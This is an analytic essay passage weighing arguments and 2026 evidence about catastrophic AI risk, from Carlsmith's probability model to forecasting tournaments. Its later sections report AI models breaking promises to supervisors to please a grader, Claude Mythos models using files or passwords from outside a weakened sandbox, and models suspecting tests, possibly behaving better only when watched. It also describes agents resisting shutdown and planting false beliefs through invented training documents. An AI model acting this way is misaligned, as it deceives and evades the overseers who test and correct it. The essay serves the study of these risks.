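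This mechanism fills the gap that Shah had identified. It makes a bad goal plausible but not nearly certain, because it assumes that the raters can't keep up. Shah had proposed using other AI systems to help the raters. In *debate*, for example, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a human judges which is better, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's tricks. Yudkowsky mainly doubted that a model trained on text would become good enough at science for the scheme to matter, but later progress in language models has made that doubt less convincing.

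### Can one system have all the good properties?

Yudkowsky compared optimists about AI to alchemists who hope for a single metal with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal. Alchemists can imagine any combination of these properties until they understand the structure of metals and discover that some properties exclude others. He concluded that any consistent story about mechanisms will be less optimistic than a forecast made by "freely combining surface desiderata".

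In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the online discussion that followed in 2022, a commenter called Vaniver defended the principle but corrected one point, saying that a consistent story can't be *more* optimistic but might be equally optimistic. Vaniver added that a single free parameter, a detail left unspecified, is enough to make someone believe the chance of doom is 5% when it is really 100%.

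Suppose a dial from 1 to 10 sets how freely an AI system may act, and the system can do valuable research only at 7 or above and is safe only at 4 or below. A proposal that never mentions the dial can truthfully say that such systems can do valuable research and that they can be safe. No setting allows both, but this becomes apparent only when someone has to choose one.

Vaniver admitted to a similar mistake about Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver disbelieved the theorem until trying, at a comment's prompting, to write out a complete voting rule. Soares recommended the same test to optimists about AI. To show that a number can be both even and odd, for example, someone would have to produce one number with both properties, and showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd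 is not enough.

Shah accepted the general point but thought it proved little. Combining the best imaginable version of every property gives a risk of about zero, and his own estimate was already much higher. He also said he was working out which properties training would select for, rather than combining them freely. An unspecified detail could make him too hopeful or too gloomy, and it would push him towards hope only if he already leaned that way, as Yudkowsky thinks nearly everyone does.

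### When multiplying gives too much, and when too little

Shah and Vaniver then turned to arithmetic. People can't check every combination of properties, so they often estimate each one separately and multiply. This is correct only if the properties are independent. In general,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the properties tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For a number picked at random from 1 to 100:

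| Properties | Answer from multiplying | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd | 50% × 50% = 25% | 0 |
| Even and divisible by 4 | 50% × 25% = 12.5% | 25% |

In the first example, from Vaniver, multiplying the probabilities makes something impossible look fairly likely. In the second, from Shah, it gives half the true probability, because every number divisible by 4 is already even. Shah concluded that the direction of the error depends on how the properties are correlated, so there is no reason to assume in advance that the result will be too optimistic.

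Vaniver's best reply was that inventors search through many designs and need only one that works, rather than picking one at random. Suppose a laboratory considers 20 designs and gives each a 50% chance of being powerful and a 20% chance of being safe. Multiplying these gives each design a 10% chance of being both. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 88%. But if no design can be both powerful and safe, the true chance is zero. If every safe design is also powerful, each design has a 20% chance of being both, and the chance that at least one works is 99%. The laboratory's estimate is therefore 88 percentage points too high in the first case and only 11 points too low in the second.

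Choosing the most promising design adds another bias. Suppose every design really has a 10% chance of working, but rough estimates put half of them at 5% and half at 15%. The estimates are right on average, yet the laboratory will build one of the designs rated at 15% and overestimate its chances.

Shah agreed that searching creates systematic errors but denied that he reasoned that way. He did not think ten schemes, each with a 10% chance of working, would solve the problem, because many schemes depend on the same facts about the world and would fail together.

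Each of them gave an example from engineering. Vaniver described an analysis of cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks. Some measures of performance improve with larger tanks and others with smaller ones. Forecasts showed great progress on all of them, apparently because people had projected each measure separately. As Vaniver read them, the forecasts required tanks to become much bigger and much smaller at once.

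Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2. To win, it seemed to need long-range planning, guesses about hidden opponents, teamwork, an understanding of cause and effect, and a way to handle an enormous number of possible moves. If each of these five abilities independently had a 50% chance of appearing, the chance of getting all five would be about 3%. As Shah understood it, even OpenAI expected to need a special method for planning at several levels. But a standard learning algorithm, with some adjustments to the rewards and training conditions, was enough, and because the abilities had this common cause, they appeared together.

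The question for AI safety is therefore whether power and safety are more like the two tank sizes or the five Dota skills. MIRI has some evidence that they are negatively correlated, like the tank sizes. Its researchers tried to design an idealised agent that pursues a goal effectively but lets people switch it off. A system that cares only about delivering parcels has a reason to resist, because it delivers none while it is off. If its designers compensate it for being switched off, it may prefer being off to working and try to provoke them into switching it off. Soares said the researchers had hoped to show that the conflict was superficial, but failed. This evidence comes from a few people's attempts with agents that maximise a fixed score, which trained systems may not closely resemble.

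Capability and safety are also plausibly correlated, because a system that understands people well enough to manage a business also understands what they would object to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, which leads back to the second step of the failure model.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the whole failure model by giving each condition a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy's form for the report's reviewers, asked them for rough probabilities too, on the grounds that these are better than words such as "plausible".

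| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
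| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the conditions' probabilities is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Progress in AI since the report has made the first two conditions much more likely. With both at 95% and the rest unchanged, the product is about 9%. Anyone who wants a figure far above or below that has to argue mainly about the third, fourth and fifth conditions.

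In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith's model requires all six of its conditions to hold for a catastrophe, whereas Soares argued in 2022 that any one of several failures would be enough. In Soares's view, people survive only if they solve the technical problem, the right people use the solution, and nobody reckless builds advanced AI first.

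Whether a forecaster lists conditions for catastrophe or conditions for survival can decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives every condition an 80% chance. Catastrophe is 33% likely if it requires all five conditions on a list, but 67% likely if survival requires all five on another. The two calculations should agree if every estimate is correct, so a large gap is a sign that some estimates are wrong.

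Finding more routes to failure raises the estimated risk only if the routes are distinct, as they are in a reactor. Twenty independent routes with a 10% chance each give an 88% chance of disaster, but if all twenty describe the same underlying problem, the chance is still 10%. One reader of Soares's essay complained that it mostly stated what he believed and gave few mechanisms, which makes it hard to tell how many separate routes he had found.

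### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like Carlsmith's are prone to an error he named the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His best-known example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and put his overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. According to Yudkowsky, people who divide an event into many stages tend to give the later ones probabilities that are too low, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, and they also overlook routes that skip a stage.

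Suppose a candidate faces six hurdles and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of clearing each one, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of clearing the first hurdle is 50%. But a candidate who clears it is probably strong, so the chance of clearing the second is 82%, and the chance keeps rising after that. The chance of clearing all six is about 27%, compared with 2% if each hurdle were an independent 50% chance. Similarly, if the first methods for aligning an AI system fail, that is a reason to think the problem is hard and that the next methods will fail too.

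Carlsmith's defenders reply that his probabilities are explicitly conditional on the earlier stages, so a critic has to show which one is too low and why. They add that critics sometimes misdescribe these probabilities. One summarised the second condition as an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build such systems, when it concerns strong incentives to build and use them. Defenders also argue that refusing to separate the stages invites the conjunction fallacy, and that a list of conditions for survival can go wrong in the same way as a list of conditions for catastrophe.

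Participants in a workshop on modelling AI risk similarly thought that Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but that a list of conditions for survival would lean towards pessimism. They also noticed that some of Carlsmith's conditions cover very different scenarios. Even if alignment is hard, a careful company might have an aligned system that helps defend against a reckless company's misaligned one. A takeover may be much less likely in that scenario than in one where every system is misaligned, but a single probability for the fifth condition has to average the two.

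### Which past cases count?

A common argument for optimism is that nearly all technologies developed for profit have been harmless or good, with a few exceptions such as leaded petrol. Companies want AI to be useful, so it should probably turn out well too. Optimists who argue this way exclude nuclear bombs because their makers meant them to kill. Pessimists instead compare AI to first attempts at difficult engineering, such as new rockets and software, which usually fail.

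Yudkowsky proposed treating a comparison as an analogy, not a forecast from a reference class, when the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. He said that the studies showing people forecasting well from past cases involve predicting repeated instances of the same kind of event, such as how late someone will buy Christmas presents based on earlier years. He worried that people choose a class that gives the answer they want and then claim the authority of good forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the post under discussion, wanted people to stop using the phrase "outside view" because, if they had to say "reference class" instead, others would ask which class they meant and why it was the best one.

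Another commenter thought the difference was only one of degree, since even with the presents, someone has to decide whether to count the last ten years or a whole adult life. The commenter thought all methods are open to abuse and the remedy is to use them more carefully.

The rule does seem to exclude the profitable technologies, since a machine that makes its own plans differs more from a fridge or a car than a fridge differs from a car. But it also excludes Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons, because rockets do not learn about human wishes from text, and evolution had no engineers watching its results and adjusting them. By his own standard these are analogies, which can suggest how AI might fail but not how often.

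Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to use many classes at once and met a further difficulty because they measure different things. Some, such as asteroids, give a risk per year, while others, such as new inventions, give a risk per event. Freitas Groff therefore combined the estimates in three separate groups: risk over 10 years, risk over 50 years and risk per event.

Without a good base rate, some optimists argue that nobody should be confident of doom because the future is hard to predict. But a security engineer who thinks a company's network is full of holes isn't reassured to hear that nobody fully understands it. As in the collider debate, the effect of doubting a model depends on how high the risk would be if the model were wrong. Suppose a failure model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, and there is a 20% chance that the model is mistaken. If the risk in that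 case would be 5%, the total risk is about 80%. If it would be 50%, the total is about 89%. To get a much lower figure, an optimist needs a reason to think the model is probably wrong, and has to say which step fails.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of others who have thought hard about the subject. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to create an AI system beyond human level, probably by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers with modest computers who find some key insights and build "a brain in a box in a basement", which then rapidly improves itself.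 He suggested that economic output might rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson's greater emphasis on computing power and accumulated knowledge fits the later history of AI better.

Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Because the examples were selected this way, we can't use them to estimate how often he is wrong.

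Critics objected that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and one compared the early forecasts to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky, unlike most students, had founded an organisation to prevent the disaster he predicted. Ngo made the more substantial objection that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often said nothing worth checking. Yudkowsky helped to identify the problem of misaligned AI long before most experts took it seriously, so Ngo would put more trust in his sense of which ideas matter than in his exact probabilities.

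Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly defended its claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that it should have explained how he picked the examples. He said he might also have dropped the one about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on rational choice. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that being early to an idea does not make someone reliable about its consequences.

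Both of them can be right, because they are discussing different uses of a forecasting record. Yudkowsky's old forecasts are a good reason to discount his near-certainty, which nobody can check directly. They are much weaker evidence about whether human ratings reward deception, which researchers can examine without trusting him.

### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They don't claim to know how this would happen. They compare their prediction to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, a novice can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves.

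This is a good answer to people who demand a detailed story, because a broad prediction has fewer parts that can be wrong. But we are sure about the ice because people have often watched ice melt, and sure about the chess program because we know it is trying to win. The comparison with chess supports the claim that people would lose a contest with a superintelligence, but not the claim that there would be one, which depends on the system's goals.

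The philosopher William MacAskill concentrated on this point in his review. He accepted that evolution shows how misalignment *can* happen, but not that it *will* happen. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones they design to expose bad behaviour. They can also shape one mind in detail throughout its training, and they have tools for looking inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such points in the book by arguing that all the testing takes place before an AI system could overpower humanity, while the methods have to work on the first attempt once it could. Shah had identified this disagreement in 2021 as one about how much people can learn from systems they still control.

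The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied to the book with a five-stage calculation. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30% that further alignment research then fails too, 40% that people don't shut the systems down after early warning signs, and 80% that the systems are able to kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying these gives a 2.6% chance that all five happen.

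A critic accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy, and the third and fourth figures do look too low. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he thought, which makes it more likely that research will also fail. If research has failed too, the systems may be good at hiding the warning signs. Raising those two figures to 60% each triples the product to 7.8%. However, the same arithmetic also counts against the book's title, because even if all five figures were 95%, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

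## Forecasts and tests of AI: how the rival approaches have scored

Nobody can yet score forecasts of what AI will do by 2100, but many of the people who made them also made short-range forecasts, some of which can now be scored. In 2026, researchers also began to test directly whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers want.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict rare disasters, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. About half were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The others were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with their own group, joined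 mixed teams, and then read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 12% and 2%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

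Superforecasters usually start from reference classes, so the gap between their risk estimates and the specialists' partly reflects the conflict between base rates and failure models. But people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the specialists' estimate even if they had no special knowledge. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, while these forecasts cover the next eighty years.

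By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall, but not on the AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
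| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favours the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent, and they largely share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models. The right figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single row. The specialists also did badly, giving these four results an average probability of only about 25%.

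### Sceptics and worriers try to settle it

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, as described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

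The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about the next few years than about later developments, such as how soon AI systems could overpower people, whether they would want to, and how well people would respond to early problems. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics' objections were therefore about timing.

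The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point.

Agreeing on a test in advance doesn't guarantee that opinions will converge. Suppose a worried person at 20% would move to 25% if the evaluator made this finding and to 10% if it didn't, while a sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1% or 0.02%. For those numbers to be consistent, the worried person must think the finding about 67% likely and the sceptic about 10% likely. The sceptic therefore expects the worried person to come down to 10%. The worried person expects the finding, which would leave the two further apart, at 25% and 1%.

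The wording of the test can also lead people who agree that the event matters to disagree about whether it has happened. A system that restarts copies of itself on computers it already controls might pass an easy version, while a harder version would require it to break into secured computers.

### Who saw the speed coming

More recent forecasts, like those from 2022, underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

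| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

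Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or the older one would return, so he often predicted something halfway between. Averaging two models this way, called a linear pool, was a reasonable response to his uncertainty. But the faster trend continued, so he repeatedly predicted too little progress.

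The most detailed forecast from the worried side was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, graded it early in 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a development the scenario puts a year away would take 16 months.

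The scenario overestimated some measures and underestimated others. It predicted that the best score on a programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the method. Averaging individual predictions gives 75%, while averaging categories, which the authors prefer, gives about 65%. They explain why they prefer the lower figure, which is to their credit, since it makes their scenario look worse.

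### From speed to danger

These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of AI capability based on how slowly technology usually advances, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic in 2022 gave a 20% chance that very powerful AI would arrive this century, and a 2% chance that it would then destroy humanity. The overall risk would be 0.4%, about the superforecasters' figure for extinction. If the sceptic now regards powerful AI as certain, the risk rises fivefold to 2%. To get to 20%, the sceptic would also need to raise the estimate that powerful AI would destroy humanity, and fast progress on mathematics tests is little evidence for that.

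Faster progress may affect the risk of failure, since it leaves less time to learn from weaker systems. But a system can become good at mathematics quickly whether or not its goals match its developers'.

Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not have greatly affected employment or the size of the economy by now. This fits the view of AI as a normal technology, but it doesn't count against the failure model, because Todd, who thought very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, expected the same.

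### Do models learn to please the grader?

The failure model makes a more specific prediction about training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As with the parcel company's system, good work alone doesn't show whether a model has learned to do the job or to score well, so researchers have to use cases where what the grader rewards differs from what people want.

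In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during training. They further trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts to give them false beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

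| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. On 14 other sets of programming tasks, the models also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, even about trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, the results changed comparatively little.

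The swap matters because a model may infer more from a single belief than the belief states. In an early experiment, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders. When the model read that EU law preferred a certain style of code, it reasoned that the leaders must endorse EU law, and used that style. Setting two authorities against each other rules out this explanation. The team also tested the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

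This behaviour is *reward-seeking*, which means thinking about what will score well and acting on it. People often confuse it with *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward but has no concept of reward. A model that considers faking a test result, then decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward even though it behaves well. The second case is more worrying for anyone who judges safety by good behaviour.

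This result has two important limits. First, the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so a hopeful developer can answer that the remedy had not been applied. Højmark and colleagues reply that such training may only teach a reward-seeker what graders like, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Second, the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and one failure to replicate on a different model doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the details of training.

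### How a habit spreads through training

Other work in 2026 tried to explain when training should produce reward-seekers. Much of it borrows from population genetics and treats habits like genes that compete. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how much a habit gains from one batch of attempts:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the habit on a logarithmic scale, $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show it, and $\bar{A}$ is how much better than average those attempts score. The constant $\kappa\eta$ depends on the training method. A habit that never appears can't get stronger, and a rare one strengthens slowly even if it works very well.

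The rule suggests why varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model practises 100 kinds of task equally often. Each kind has a special trick that appears in 10% of attempts at that kind and is useless elsewhere. Asking "what does the grader want?" appears in only 1% of attempts, but it helps with every kind as much as that kind's trick does. Across all attempts, each trick appears in 0.1% and the question in 1%, so the question gains ten times as fast. With only five kinds of task, each trick would appear in 2% of all attempts and gain twice as fast as the question.

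The two are equal at ten kinds of task. If the question were ten times rarer to begin with, it would take 100. *Physics of RL*, an online essay with a more careful toy model, found a similar trade-off: however rare reward-seeking is at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The essay appeared by March 2026, before the o3 results, so its theory could not have been fitted to them. But those results concern *more* training, not more varied training, so they confirm the prediction only loosely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from several organisations, offers a general framework for measuring which pressures spread a trait, and also predicts that variety favours strategies that work everywhere.

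A trait can spread even when nothing rewards it. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a useless trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

By the same arithmetic, if developers can make a bad habit score below average, $\bar{A}$ becomes negative and the habit should shrink. In the Beam report, changes to the reward suppressed misbehaviour about as much as the rule predicted, which supports the optimists' claim that developers can train out faults they can see. This method doesn't help with a reward-seeker that guesses the grader's wishes correctly, because its attempts score no worse than an honest model's.

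Training in good behaviour can generalise too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model's behaviour on quite different tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced this with a smaller open model in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), and found that the model also became harder to corrupt with requests to play a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was too poor to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

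### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

The clearest good news seems to come from Anthropic's safety tests of November 2026. Testers put models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed computing environment, and counted how often the models used files or passwords from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 had done so in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to a Help Net Security report that month.

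The new model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test, and in 96% of cases an early version of the model considered that it might be in a safety evaluation.

Suspicion could in principle explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 still left the sandbox 39% of the time when it suspected nothing, but never when it suspected a test, and it was suspicious in 92% of scenarios, testers would see it leave in 8% × 39%, or 3.1%, of them. This is an extreme assumption, because a model that mentions the possibility of a test may not believe it. The 96% also comes from different scenarios, so the two figures shouldn't be combined. But the headline rate alone can't rule out suspicion as the full explanation. Testers would learn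 more from the rate in scenarios where the model showed no suspicion. A rate of about 3% there would point to a real improvement, and anything near 39% would point to a model that behaves better only when it suspects a test.

Neither side had predicted a specific rate. Both views allow for a fall in the rate, which could result from deception under the failure model or from developers' corrections under the optimistic view. If anything, the 39% was the more informative number, because a patient deceiver would not have left so often during a test. This suggests that Mythos 5 was not a patient deceiver and that developers do get some smaller failures to learn from.

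### What the tests are worth

The failure model is that ordinary training tends to produce systems with the wrong goals, which good behaviour in tests can hide. The optimistic view is that training, with corrections along the way, mostly produces what developers intend. The probabilities below are rough guesses.

| Result | If the failure model is right | If the optimistic view is right | Favours |
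|---|---|---|---|
| Late versions of o3 follow the grader much more | 75% | 30% | Failure model, 2.5 to 1 |
| Olmo 3 shows no such effect | 40% | 65% | Optimists, 1.6 to 1 |
| New rewards suppress Beam's misbehaviour | 85% | 95% | Optimists, 1.1 to 1 |
| Good traits spread well in one model, weakly in others | 40% | 60% | Optimists, 1.5 to 1 |
| Mythos 5.2 rarely leaves the sandbox but suspects tests | 60% | 70% | Optimists, 1.2 to 1 |

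Multiplied together, these likelihood ratios favour the optimists by about 1.3 to 1, which would lower someone's confidence in the failure model from 50% to 44%. Changing the estimates for one result can reverse this. Anyone who gives the o3 result a 15% chance under the optimistic view and 80% under the failure model gets 1.7 to 1 in favour of the failure model and ends at 63%. Either way, a year of experiments has shifted a fair-minded observer's view less than the four test scores shifted opinion about the speed of AI.

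A better experiment would test something on which the two views make different predictions. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method could measure other tendencies that models hide when they suspect a test. Researchers could use invented documents to convince one copy of a model that nobody monitors a certain kind of computer system, and another that somebody always does, then compare how often each leaves its sandbox. If a large difference has a 70% chance under the failure model and 15% under the optimistic view, finding one would favour the failure model by nearly 5 to 1. Finding none would favour the optimistic view by nearly 3 to 1, provided that the researchers could show both copies had believed the documents.
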